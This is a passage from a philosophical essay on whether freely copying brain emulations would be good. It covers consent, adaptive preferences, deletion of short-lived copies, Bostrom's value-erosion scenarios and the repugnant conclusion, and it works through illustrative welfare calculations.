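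*The Economics of Workaholism* treats overwork as an addiction in the economist's sense, like smoking. It reports evidence from two long-running American surveys that is consistent with workaholism among highly educated people with high incomes, particularly in their decisions about retirement. Hanson expects investors to scan people like these.

An enthusiast and a joyless addict might both agree to have a copy made that works 12 hours a day. If they were equally productive, a lender would have no reason to prefer either. Hanson's defence is convincing for the enthusiast. For the addict, it relies on treating a compulsion to work as a sign that the work is worthwhile, but we don't usually treat a smoker's compulsion to smoke as a sign that smoking is worthwhile.

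### Deciding on a copy's behalf

An original who decides carefully can still be wrong about the copy's prospects, and competition would favour optimistic mistakes. In the invented profession described earlier, the subsistence level is $1,500 and the neutral level is $1,800. Suppose 1,000 lawyers estimate the neutral level, and each will allow copies at any wage above her estimate. The estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of $80. The lowest of them will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations below the average, or around $1,540. The most optimistic lawyer undercuts everyone else, so pay falls to that level and her copies have lives below neutral, even though the average estimate was correct.

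Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value. The curse gets worse with more candidates. With 10 lawyers, pay would stop falling at around $1,680, and with a million it would fall to subsistence.

Emulations would have an unusually good way to correct such errors, because they could watch older copies of themselves doing the same jobs. Hanson thinks this would give them a good picture of their future lives. If the copies at $1,540 were miserable, they could tell the original, and she could stop.

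This remedy works only if someone asks the right version of her, because a file saved before the first bad month contains a lawyer who is still optimistic. If an employer needed only that file's consent, it could restart the file every Monday and get the same cheerful answer. A commenter on Hanson's defence of workaholics imagined a more elaborate case, in which an emulation enjoys a month in a simulated paradise followed by three weeks with a motivational coach. Its owner then saves a file and runs a new copy from it for every big job. Each copy would be sincerely eager to start, no matter how the previous one felt by the end.

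Better information would not help if the original didn't care what happened to the copy. Another LessWrong commenter argued that it would be easy to find people who would consent to copying with almost no assurances, such as egoists who do not identify with their copies. Originals would be more tempted to consent if investors paid them for permission, since they would keep the fee while the copies did the work. Many people would probably hesitate because they would expect to wake up as the copy. But competition would favour those who didn't, and their reservation wages would not be evidence of their copies' welfare.

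### Getting used to it

A copy that started out unhappy might come to accept its life. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people adjust what they want to what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Amartya Sen has argued that very deprived people may report little dissatisfaction because they have learned to expect little, so their contentment is a poor measure of how well off they are.

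In the 1994 article, Hanson predicts that once copies of the people with the most extreme values have taken over, further change will depend on how fast people's values can drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. He mentions that investors could speed this up with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, rerunning the experiment from identical starting points until something worked. He does not advocate this, and suspects that ordinary human values are flexible enough to make it unnecessary.

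Only some adaptation is suspicious. Someone who goes blind and discovers a love of music has found a real source of pleasure, and her life has improved. But someone who stops missing her friends because she never has time to see them has lost a desire, which may or may not leave her better off. Discounting people's contentment whenever their circumstances look bad is also dangerous, since it lets comfortable observers overrule the poor about their own lives. Hanson could add that our own tastes for leisure and adventure are adaptations too, to the conditions in which our ancestors lived.

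Emulations would allow a comparison that is impossible with humans. Suppose an emulation has worked for ten years without a holiday and says it is content. Somebody restores the version saved at the start, shows it a record of the ten years and asks whether it would accept them. If the earlier version says yes, the later one's contentment looks trustworthy. If it is horrified, there is no obvious reason to trust the version without the experience over the one worn down by it. A third version that had spent the ten years in easier conditions might help to decide, but it would have adapted to those conditions.

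### Copies that last an afternoon

The consent argument also has to cover spurs, the copies that last a working day or less. A spur cannot go on living even if it wants to, so the second premise is hard to apply to spurs.

In the talk, Hanson compares a spur to a party guest who has taken a drug that will erase her memory of the evening. Towards the end, she could think of herself as a new creature about to die, or she could expect to wake up tomorrow as usual with a gap in her memory. Hanson predicts that emulations will take the second, more relaxed view, "not because it's philosophically correct" but because a competitive world selects for it.

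The guest's brain carries on into the next day, whereas the original has lived separately from the spur since the moment of copying, and this difference might be important. If survival requires the same brain process to continue, every deletion is a death, however short the copy's life. If survival consists in the continuation of memories, character and plans, as the philosopher Derek Parfit broadly held, it comes in degrees. When a copy is deleted after spending an hour on a tax return, almost everything it would lose survives in its original, so the deletion is closer to forgetting an afternoon. A copy that has run for ten years, married and changed its religion loses nearly everything it now cares about, even though its original survives.

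Between these extremes, one rough test is whether the original can and will carry on with whatever the copy cares about at the end. For most office tasks, the answer is probably yes. But a spur that fell in love an hour before it ended would have something to lose.

If deletion is only forgetting, the person who agreed in the morning is the same person who does the work and wakes up the next day. Their consent is then fairly secure, since we let patients consent to procedures under drugs that erase the memory. But the survivor's testimony is no longer good evidence of what the work was like. Scott Alexander's holidaymaker, who remembers none of its copies' shifts, could sincerely report a wonderful life whether those shifts were fascinating or wretched, and forgetting a wretched shift doesn't make it any less miserable.

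If deletion is instead death, each spur is a separate person with a very short life. That life could still be worth living, since an hour of absorbing work may be better than no life at all. But the more a spur wants to go on living, the more it loses by being deleted, so the evidence that its life is good is also evidence that deleting it does harm. A spur that doesn't mind being deleted isn't harmed in this way, but it also lacks the wish to go on living that would have been evidence that its life is good.

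If a copy that agreed to be deleted changes its mind, its memory of having agreed does not settle whether deleting it is acceptable. Its employer must either support an extra emulation on a wage that covered only an afternoon or delete somebody who is asking to live. Hanson told Armstrong that any competitive scenario contains a lot of "death" in a broad sense, but that this need not mean much terror, which depends on framing and psychology. He is probably right about the terror, but that leaves open whether deletion harms a copy that is not afraid of it.

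### What consent shows on three theories of welfare

Consent matters most if a good life is one in which people get what they want. On this preference account, a copy that wants its life, including the long hours and low pay, is doing well even if the rest of us would hate that life. But the copy may not share the original's preferences, and many versions of the theory count only what people would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly. The writer Brian Tomasik leans towards such a version, and his *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) also explores a hybrid that gives the brain's systems for pleasure and suffering more weight than the systems that override them. On the hybrid view, a driven worker's wish to continue might count for less than the misery she was pushing through.

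Hedonists think that only pleasure and suffering matter, so for them consent is at most evidence that a life is good. This evidence is decent for ordinary people but poor for people whom lenders chose for their readiness to consent. Because an emulation's brain is software, hedonists might get better evidence by examining the activity that accompanies pleasure and pain, if anyone learns to interpret it.

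Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. Caplan's humble workaholic could achieve a great deal but have poor friendships, and be just as content as if its friendships were good. On these theories, consent helps show that a life is good mainly if the list includes running one's own life, and even then only if the copy is free to stop.

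The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* notes that these theories may diverge sharply only in highly unusual cases, such as John Rawls's example of a person devoted to counting blades of grass. A copy that exists for an hour, or that a lender picked from a million people for its low demands, is arguably such a case. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) warns that many moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. One such assumption may be that people who say they are glad to be alive were not chosen for saying so.

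None of the three theories guarantees that the reservation wage stays above the neutral level. It is most likely to stay above that level when most well-informed people would accept the same terms and copies who have lived on those terms would accept them again. But if employers hire whoever asks for the least, the terms would gradually move away from those that most people would accept.

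## Would selection remove what makes these lives good?

Even if the first emulations live well and sincerely agree to every copy, employers would still choose which of them to copy next, and over many rounds those choices could change what emulations are like. This danger, called value erosion, is probably the most serious objection to the claim that restriction is unnecessary, because perfect evidence that the first generation was happy would not rule it out.

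Bostrom describes two ways in which it could happen, though he doesn't predict either.

### Outsourcing the mind

In the first scenario, neuroscience advances until engineers can isolate a single mental ability, such as arithmetic, as a module and connect it to parts of other people's minds. Modules built to a common standard would work with more partners and earn more, so modules would become more alike. An emulation that needed its accounts done could rent an arithmetic module for a few minutes and stop maintaining its own. It could hire another module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to examine its goals and run its affairs.

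Some emulations would prefer to do these things themselves. Bostrom compares them to people who knit their own cardigans. These emulations would pay more for the same results, and cheaper minds would replace them over time.

Consciousness could disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. Each rental saves money, and the first few seem harmless, since using a calculator doesn't make a person less conscious. But the process could end with many specialised modules, or vast colonies of them, and nothing that resembles a person. Bostrom likens these structures to corporations and states, which are complex and pursue goals, but which most of us value only for what they do for people. He calls a society made up entirely of them "uninhabited", however rich it might be. He thinks a conscious mind matters equally on neurons or silicon, so he isn't objecting to machines replacing humans as such.

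Scott Alexander takes the idea further in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014). The title refers to Bostrom's later book, which likens the mindless economy to a Disneyland without children. Alexander is "pretty sure" that Malthusian competition among minds that can edit themselves and each other must remove everything that does not directly raise output, including love, family and art. An agent that gave up income on principle would end up with fewer resources, and after perhaps a million years no such agents would be left.

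He pictures the survivors as tiny, extremely fast and acting almost entirely on reflex. If someone brought a one-metre sphere of this economy to Earth in a sealed container, scientists might not realise that it contained agents. They would find a volume of space that followed odd laws, much as someone who leaves a plate of agar outside sees white spots appear without knowing that microbes are competing there.

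Alexander then offers a slightly hopeful speculation, which he labels "total crackpottery". Patterns in this economy might begin to copy themselves, as some patterns do in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules. They might evolve and eventually become intelligent, with the economy serving as their physics, and might then fall into a Malthusian trap of their own. Even if this happened, the new minds would not help those that competition had already removed.

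His claim that competition must strip minds of everything that doesn't help them compete is too strong. Competition removes a trait only if the trait is a disadvantage and variants without it exist. Nobody knows whether consciousness meets both conditions. If consciousness depends only on what a system does, a colony of modules that jointly does everything a person does may well be conscious, though perhaps in a very strange way. If it depends on how the system is organised, a more efficient organisation might lack it. We can't rule out the second possibility, and that is enough for Bostrom's purposes.

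### Work and nothing else

In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious but lose nearly everything they might enjoy. Bostrom lists things people do for their own sake, from jokes and dancing to friendship and parenthood. We enjoy these things because enjoying them was useful to our ancestors. In an economy of copies, the most useful trait might be a willingness to do dull, repetitive work without a break, to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

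This scenario doesn't require an exotic redesign of the mind. An emulation that costs $24 a day to run and earns $1.50 an hour has to work for all 16 of its waking hours. An equally able one that plays the piano for an hour a day works for 15 hours, so it needs $1.60 an hour. The first can charge about 6 per cent less than the pianist, and employers who care only about cost will copy it.

### How much does past progress prove?

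An optimist might argue that past progress makes further progress likely. Evolution began with single cells and produced creatures that write poetry, and the last few centuries have brought much longer and richer lives. Bostrom calls this belief the Panglossian view, after Pangloss, the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*.

He has two objections. The first is that an observation selection effect distorts the record, which means that we could only ever have seen certain kinds of evidence. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life arose, it died out before anyone could wonder about its origins. Everyone who did wonder would live on one of the remaining planets and would look back on a long history of progress. They would see the same history if progress were nearly inevitable. Provided the universe has enough planets for some observers to arise either way,

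P(observers see long progress | progress is common) = P(observers see long progress | progress is rare) ≈ 1,

so seeing such a history is no evidence for either hypothesis.

Some philosophers would dispute this, because they think our existence is evidence for hypotheses on which observers are common. The argument also applies only to the part of history that had to happen before anyone could look back on it. If incomes had stagnated after 1800, people would still have been around to notice, so the selection effect can't explain away modern prosperity.

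Bostrom also objects that even if evolution had reliably produced good things in the past, it might stop doing so when conditions change. He thinks the present is an unusual period because human nature is in evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our desires evolved in very different conditions and do not maximise our number of descendants today. If they did, men would donate as much sperm as they could to sperm banks.

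If technology and society stayed as they are, Bostrom expects that people would evolve a stronger wish for children or an aversion to birth control, unless cultural change came first. He mentions the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children on average according to a 1953 study. If such a group began as 1 per cent of a population, none of its children left, and its women had nine children each while everyone else had two, it would make up nearly half of the population after three generations. In real groups some children do leave, which slows this growth a great deal. Still, the small families and long holidays of rich countries may be possible only because selection has not yet adapted people to modern conditions.

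Guive Assadi makes a similar point about institutions in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* He argues that technology has changed so quickly in recent centuries that selection has had little time to eliminate practices that put a society at a disadvantage. For example, many countries regulate nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. If technological change slowed, such choices might become harder to sustain.

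### How fast could copies change?

Selection cannot act among perfect copies, because they do not differ, and Bostrom expects emulations could check that each copy was identical before running it. But a copy would start to change as soon as it began to learn, and emulations that enhanced themselves or borrowed one another's modules would change in ways nobody could fully predict. The first emulations would also differ from one another, since some people would happily give up leisure to multiply. Bostrom thinks preventing all new variation might require banning individual experimentation and enhancement, which he considers undesirable in itself.

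The speed of change depends heavily on how large an advantage the workaholics have. Suppose that 1 emulation in 1,000 has no interest in leisure, and that the number of such emulations grows by 1 per cent more each week than the number of others. After two years they would still be less than 0.3 per cent of the population, and they would take about 13 years to reach half. With an advantage of 10 per cent a week, they would be about 95 per cent of the population after two years. If the age of emulations lasts only a year or two, as Hanson guesses, then on these invented figures selection could leave the population almost unchanged or replace nearly all of it before the age ends.

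### What competition might keep

One reason to hope that competition would spare some of what we value is that minds may be hard to take apart. Bostrom grants that an arithmetic module might have to fit a particular language module, and both a particular executive module, in which case the most efficient unit could be about the size of a human mind.

Bostrom points to economists' work on why firms exist, which began with Ronald Coase. Firms could buy everything they need from outsiders, but it costs money to find suppliers, agree terms and check the work, so they do many things themselves. A mind might keep doing its own arithmetic for a similar reason. However, he suspects that human-style minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. Software can send large amounts of information between the parts of different minds, which would make outsourcing easier.

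Hanson supposes that engineers could copy a brain while knowing little about how the whole works. If so, the difficulty of taking minds apart should protect early emulations well, but it would protect later ones less as neuroscience improved. A worker whose mind stayed intact could still lose all its leisure.

Another hope is that enjoyment improves work. If an hour at the piano made the pianist about 7 per cent more productive for the rest of the day, she would match her rival's output, and with a larger gain she would exceed it. Many people do work better when they are rested and interested. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* quotes a saying that what people need to be happy is something to be enthusiastic about, and enthusiasm is certainly useful to an employer.

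But fear can also make people work. Assadi suggests that digital minds might evolve to enjoy their jobs more or to be more afraid of doing them badly. Effort might also increase with no change in enjoyment, as it seems to have done in the mutant mice. Many of the things on Bostrom's list, such as parenthood, would have little to do with a copy's job. A hedonist might not mind losing them if the workers were happy, but on an objective-list theory the loss could be great.

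Biologists offer another reason for hope, which is that animal traits that look wasteful can be signals of fitness. A peacock's tail is a heavy burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so weaker birds can't fake the signal. Human jokes, music and poetry may have spread partly because they advertise a good brain. If future minds also needed to prove their quality, play might survive as a signal, and perhaps even consciousness.

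Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. First, many natural displays exist to attract mates, which emulations would not need because they would reproduce by copying. Second, minds might find ways to prove their qualities that use fewer resources. Bankers already rely more on a borrower's financial statements than on his watch, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly. Third, a costly signal need not be worth having. Bostrom's examples include gang violence and the public destruction of wealth at Kwakiutl potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest.

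The point about auditing seems particularly strong for emulations, because an employer could run a trial copy and see how well it works. But better ways to signal do not always replace worse ones. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, one commenter mentions Bryan Caplan's view that much of education signals conformity. Someone who tries to show conformity in a new and easier way looks like a nonconformist, so the old way can last. Some displays might survive this way, though there is no particular reason to expect them to be the ones we enjoy.

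*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to an essay by Alexander about the evils of competition, argues that niceness can win. It suggests that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish people, and that the results change if people are only 95 per cent selfish. That may well be true of people now, but over many rounds of copying, the unselfish 5 per cent would also be under selection. It would last only if kindness helped its owner compete, for instance by making them a trusted partner.

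### Could the others survive alongside?

Bostrom describes two ways that eudaemonic agents, those that keep consciousness and pastimes, could be outcompeted. They could lose their resources and die out, or they could survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth keeps falling. He calls even the second outcome a disaster, because the more competitive agents would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives.

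This judgement depends on what one compares the outcome with. If the share of the economy held by agents with pastimes fell from 100 to 1 per cent while the economy grew a thousandfold, they would have ten times as much wealth as before. Bostrom accepts that productive agents without experiences could benefit agents with pastimes in this way. But the outcome looks much worse if a different policy would have let the agents with pastimes have all of the larger economy.

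He also doubts that private wealth would keep the others safe. More productive agents might take their property, by force or by influencing the law. Their own descendants might gradually lose interest in leisure. Millions of people might want joyful minds to exist in the distant future, but each might spend her money on something else because her own contribution would make almost no difference.

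The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the same problem over a much longer period in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), which is about a future in which AI has made human labour obsolete. He asks whether good values have built-in disadvantages against "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake. One commenter on the talk took the problem seriously but did not expect to lose everything. They guessed that letting the locusts compete freely would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 per cent, and thought serious safeguards would be necessary if defenders did not have a large enough advantage in space combat.

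### Should we disown our descendants?

Hanson's reply applies even if competition preserves nothing we like. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, he imagines parents tempted to disown a child, perhaps for refusing to fight in a war or for working for a cigarette company. They may be right to do it if the child has betrayed their deepest values. But they should first find out how the child lives, and ask whether patriotism is one of those values or only an opinion they once adopted in support of something deeper. Foragers often criticised how neighbouring farmers lived, and farmers criticised industrial life. Hanson asks us to study the next era from its residents' point of view, including what they enjoy, what makes them proud and what they dislike about us.

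The historian Ian Morris's theory supports part of this. According to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, cultures move towards whatever way of organising society captures the most energy, and people then conclude that this way is the most virtuous. If so, our horror at a life of constant work may reflect our own economy more than any truth about value. But the theory also makes our descendants' approval of their own era weaker evidence that it is good, since they would approve of whichever system had prevailed.

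Hanson had made a related charge in an earlier paper, that some disputes over how far to make our descendants resemble us come from "moral arrogance", in which at least one side overestimates its ability to know what is best. Peter (2005) agrees with him in *Truth and Human Nature*. In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson traces the wish to protect shared human values from competition to a "forager view". This may well explain why so many people find the wish natural, but it does not show that they are mistaken.

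The history of farming also gives Hanson's argument less support than it needs. Assadi notes that early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the foragers they displaced. A forager who had carefully studied the first few thousand years of farming might reasonably have disowned the farmers. We are glad that farming won partly because we enjoy benefits that came much later. In the *Superintelligence 18* discussion, one commenter warned that winners write such history using their own values. Another replied that the pharaohs would have envied our painless dentistry. This suggests that it is better to test whether well-informed ancestors would find something in the new life that they already cared about than whether descendants approve of themselves.

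Hanson's advice works best for a future in which experience is unfamiliar. Suppose an emulation runs at a thousand times human speed, lives among copies of itself and loves its work on tax law. If this life sounds dreadful to us, we can ask the emulation about it, and its answers could change our minds. The advice also applies to conscious workers who have nothing but drudgery, since they too have a point of view. If they turned out to enjoy nothing, studying them would confirm Bostrom's fear.

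In the mindless economy, however, there would be no point of view to study. Its modules might produce cheerful sentences about pride in their work if someone paid for them, but they would feel no pride. People object to this future precisely because nobody would be there, so they are unlike a parent who disowns a child with interests and feelings of her own. Hanson's argument therefore can't defend the mindless economy. But he offers it in defence of the next era, which he expects copies of particular people to inhabit. If those emulations are conscious, his advice covers them, and the mindless economy would have to come later.

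### When does competition decide?

Assadi asks more generally when people get to choose their future. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Competition that people set up deliberately, such as an election, does not count. His main historical example is farming, which produced more food from the same land. Farmers could therefore outnumber foragers in fights over territory, and the foragers had to move, die or start farming.

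Competition could determine the distant future in two ways. If technology eventually stopped advancing, the most competitive way of life might remain dominant indefinitely. Or competition might change what decision-makers want before they choose. Digital minds could lose traits that no longer helped them compete, as whales lost their feet, and then freely choose a future that we would have hated. This is a problem for anyone who wants to wait and see how free copying turns out, because by then selection would have shaped the people who judge the results.

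Assadi thinks a world government could prevent an evolutionary future. Such a government would be one form of Bostrom's remedy, a singleton that taxes or subsidises different kinds of mind. Strong agreements among separate powers might also work. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. The remaining possibility is that defence becomes so much easier than attack that a group can ignore its rivals, as some remote islanders could before farmers had ships to reach them. Emulations that wanted leisure would need some economic independence as well as safety from attack, because a community that had to rent its hardware could still be priced out of it.

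If competition is bound to decide whenever all three protections are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these).

Someone who puts each of the three probabilities on the right at 50 per cent should think an evolutionary future at least 12.5 per cent likely. If the three are equal, the lower bound falls below 1 per cent only when each is below about 22 per cent. Assadi gives no estimates of his own, and he says the result should be reduced to allow for the chance that humanity dies out first. He aims to show how much someone has to be confident about before dismissing the possibility.

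Assadi credits the term "value erosion" to Allan Dafoe, who used it for the risk that competition permanently and drastically reduces what the future could have been worth. Assadi finds this plausible because being good and being competitive are different properties, and it would be surprising if they always went together. But he leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. He adds that if we worry about value erosion because we think competition shapes history more than decisions do, we should also doubt that our decisions could stop it.

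## Does a larger population of modest lives make the world better?

Suppose competition spares most of what makes the copies' lives good but leaves each copy only slightly above the neutral level. A defender of free copying can still argue that a vast population with lives they are glad to have is better than the small, comfortable population a copy limit would allow. Whether it is better depends on what an extra life adds to the world, which philosophers have debated for decades.

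### What does one more copy add?

On the total view, adding a copy whose life is a little better than neutral improves the world by the amount of welfare in that life, as long as its arrival makes nobody else worse off. If others do lose welfare, we subtract their loss.

The average view ranks populations by welfare per head, so the copy makes the world worse if its welfare is below average, even though it is glad to exist and has harmed nobody. In a world of rich humans, almost every copy on subsistence wages would pull the average down. The encyclopedia article *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) includes the average view among those with counterintuitive results of their own. For example, if everyone alive were in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony would raise the average.

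Critical-level views count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some positive threshold. A life between neutral and the threshold makes the world worse, as Petersen notes in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*. This rules out vast populations of barely good lives, but it can favor adding miserable lives instead. Suppose the threshold is 1. A thousand copies with a welfare of 0.1 each count as −900, while a hundred people with a welfare of −5 each count as −600. If we had to add one group or the other, the view implies that we should add the hundred miserable people.

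Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. A copy that is never made misses nothing, so on a strict version of the view, the copies' good lives are no reason to make them. Copying is then good or bad only because of its effects on people who already exist, such as the investors who profit and the lawyers who lose their jobs.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that this strict version would also give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. Karnofsky explains why in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*. A climate policy affects who meets whom and when, so different people are born under different policies, and the policy makes no fixed group of future people better off.

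Many people who dislike the strict version still think we should avoid creating miserable lives but have no duty to create happy ones. Karnofsky's dialogue raises a problem for this view too. Every new life carries some risk of being bad. If possible misery counts against creating a life and possible happiness counts for nothing, a person's own prospects can only be a reason not to create them. On that reasoning, banning copying would be an improvement unless the copies did enough for existing people, and the same is true of ending human births.

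Person-affecting views may be more favorable to speeding up a digital mind than to copying it, though the two are very similar. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a digital mind can gain more experienced time by running faster, and that the gain goes to someone who already exists. A lawyer who doubles her speed uses about as much computing as two lawyers at the old speed and does about as much work. On a person-affecting view, her extra year of experience can count as a benefit to her, but the same year lived by a new copy would count as neither good nor bad.

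### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On the total view, some much larger population whose members' lives were barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with a very high quality of life, because enough small amounts of welfare add up to more than any large amount. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. He imagined the lives in the larger population as drab, with nothing but muzak and potatoes, or as a mixture of ecstasy and agony in which the ecstasy slightly outweighs the agony.

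Some philosophers think we should accept the repugnant conclusion. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) compares three worlds. World A contains one million people, each with a welfare of 100. World A+ contains the same million people at 101, plus 99 million others at 1. World Z contains the same 100 million people as A+, but all at 3.

A+ seems better than A because everyone in A gains and the newcomers are glad to exist. Z seems better than A+ because it has higher total and average welfare, shared more equally. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

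Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of these steps. Some philosophers deny that if Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z must be better than A. Huemer replies that someone with circular preferences would pay a little to swap A for A+, a little more to swap A+ for Z, and more again to get back to A. *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears, 2022) reports formal proofs that nobody can avoid the conclusion without giving something else up.

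Hanson's forecast is closer to A+ than to Z, because humans who own shares would grow richer while a vast number of copies arrived with modest lives. Someone could accept that world and still reject the move to Z, which would take nearly everything from the original million.

But Huemer's argument for A+ depends on everyone in A gaining, and a lawyer whose pay falls fiftyfold does not gain unless somebody compensates her. Huemer also compares A+ only with a world that has no newcomers. His argument therefore gives us no reason to prefer A+ to a world with fewer newcomers who live better, which is what a moderate copy limit would be meant to produce.

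### Should we trust the repugnance?

Huemer thinks two biases distort our reaction to the repugnant conclusion. When we compare A with Z, we tend to imagine living in each, and we would rather live in A. But this ignores how many people live in Z, and the dispute is about whether that number matters. We are also bad at imagining large numbers, so a billion lives feel much like a million.

Parfit (2016) rejected the explanation about large numbers. He argued that even if we cannot picture a very large population, we understand the claim that no number of barely good lives would be better than many very good ones. I think he is right that we understand it, but understanding a claim about every possible number does not make us good judges of whether it is true.

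Torbjörn Tännsjö (2002) argues in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* that the conclusion is misnamed. As Petersen reconstructs his reasoning, people recoil because they picture Z as a huge camp whose inmates are far worse off than themselves. But Tännsjö believes that even affluent people in rich countries have lives barely worth living. If he is right, people in Z would be about as well off as we are.

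Petersen finds this hard to believe. Suppose an affluent man loses an arm and must swap golf and tennis for chess and darts, which he enjoys much less. His life is significantly worse but surely still worth living, so before the accident it must have been well above neutral. Tännsjö answers that members of a disabled people's organisation told him that, once they had adapted, their lives were no worse than before. Petersen accepts that this is often true. But he taught philosophy for a year to mentally ill people at a day care centre, and they described their lives as much worse than before they became ill, though still worth living.

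Even if Tännsjö is right about our lives, a small population with much better lives might still be better than a large one with lives like ours. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius thinks it obviously would be. Petersen is less sure. He imagines choosing between a drug that would give his father another 50 very happy years and a new child who would live about as well as his father does now. It isn't obvious that he should choose the drug. The example is somewhat persuasive, though parents usually want a child for her own sake, whereas an employer wants a copy for its work.

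Petersen also distinguishes two kinds of life that we might call barely worth living. In one, the total welfare of the whole life is just above zero. In the other, each day is just above neutral, so a long life could contain a lot of welfare in total. The difference matters for emulations because their lives could vary so much in length. A spur that exists for an afternoon has very little total welfare even if the afternoon is delightful, while a fast copy might experience centuries. A defender of the total view should therefore count hours of experience instead of the number of lives.

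In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists, including Zuber, Venkatesh and Tännsjö, published a joint statement in *Utilitas*, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, but they disagree about why that implication should not be decisive against it. They do not endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they take no position on whether avoiding the conclusion would count in a theory's favour.

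One of their reasons is that views that are supposed to avoid the conclusion lead to a similar one when new lives are added to a fixed population, such as everyone who lived in the past. Suppose 10,000 people have lived so far, with an average welfare of zero. Adding 10 people at 100 raises the average to about 0.1, but adding 10,000 people at 1 raises it to 0.5. On the average view, adding the 10,000 is therefore better. Someone who holds this view and thinks that most past lives were close to neutral might have to welcome mass copying.

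Another reason is that the much larger population might never be possible. A theory that implies the repugnant conclusion may still recommend nothing repugnant when resources are limited. This suggests that a defender of free copying could win the argument about the repugnant conclusion without showing that free copying is best.

### Sharing out a fixed stock

An invented example shows why. Suppose that 1,000 units of resources are available each year and that the copies share them equally. All lives are equally long, and everyone's neutral level is an income of 1. A copy's welfare is the natural logarithm of its income *c*, so welfare is zero at the neutral level and each doubling of income adds the same amount. The number of copies is 1,000 / *c*, and their total welfare is

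(1,000 / *c*) × ln *c*.

| Income of each copy | Number of copies | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 909 | 0.095 | 87 |
| 2.72 | 368 | 1.00 | 368 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.30 | 230 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.61 | 46 |

If free competition pushes income down to 1.1, it produces by far the most copies but less than a quarter of the welfare that the same resources could provide. Each copy uses a whole unit to reach the neutral level, and only the remaining tenth of a unit makes its life better than neutral. Total welfare is highest when income is *e*, or about 2.72, which a limit of 368 copies would achieve. Even a limit of 100 would produce much more welfare than free competition.

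In this example, a limit below about 23 copies loses more welfare by preventing lives than free competition loses through poverty, so a limit of 10 would be worse than no limit. An advocate of the total view therefore has reason to oppose a severe limit but support a moderate one.

None of this contradicts the repugnant conclusion. About 3,860 copies on an income of 1.1 would have as much welfare as the best population in the table, and a larger number would have more. But they would need over 4,200 units of resources, and there are only 1,000.

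The harm from free competition depends mostly on how far above neutral it leaves people. If income stopped falling at 2, there would be 500 copies with a total welfare of 347, which is 94 per cent of the maximum, so a limit would hardly be worth imposing. If income fell to 0.9, there would be 1,111 copies with a total welfare of −117, which is worse than having no copies.

Other theories rank the rows differently. On the average view, the 10 rich copies are best. On a critical-level view with a threshold of 1, the best outcome is about 135 copies with an income of 7.39 each, and free competition scores −822, far worse than having no copies at all.

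The figures are only illustrations, and they depend heavily on the shape of the welfare curve. If welfare levelled off faster as income rose, as in the formula 1 − 1 / *c*, the best income would be 2. If welfare rose by one unit for every unit of income above the neutral level, the total would be 1,000 minus the number of copies. The total view would then favour a single very rich copy, because each extra copy would use up one unit of income to reach the neutral level.

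### When the copies produce

The example is biased against copying because its copies consume resources without producing any. Hanson's lawyer earns her own living, so her arrival may leave other people little worse off.

Suppose that *N* copies produce *F*(*N*) units between them and share the output equally, so that each consumes *c* = *F*(*N*) / *N*. If *u*(*c*) is the welfare of each, the total is

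*W* = *N* × *u*(*F*(*N*) / *N*).

One more copy adds its own welfare, *u*(*c*). It also adds its marginal product, *F*′(*N*), which is the extra output that its work makes possible, and it consumes *c*. If it consumes more than it adds, the other copies have to give up the difference, and each unit they lose costs them the marginal utility of income, *u*′(*c*). The effect on the total is therefore

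d*W* / d*N* = *u*(*c*) − *u*′(*c*) × (*c* − *F*′(*N*)).

The total is highest when this is zero, so that

*u*(*c*) = *u*′(*c*) × (*c* − *F*′(*N*)).

Economists call this the Sidgwick–Meade rule, after the philosopher Henry Sidgwick and the economist James Meade. Under this rule, we should keep adding people until a newcomer's welfare only just offsets what everyone else loses by supporting them.

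To get a number from the rule, suppose that output is proportional to *N* raised to the power *a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1. A copy's marginal product is then *a* times average output. In a competitive market, *a* would also be labour's share of income. With logarithmic welfare, the rule becomes

ln *c* = 1 − *a*, so *c* = *e*^(1 − *a*).

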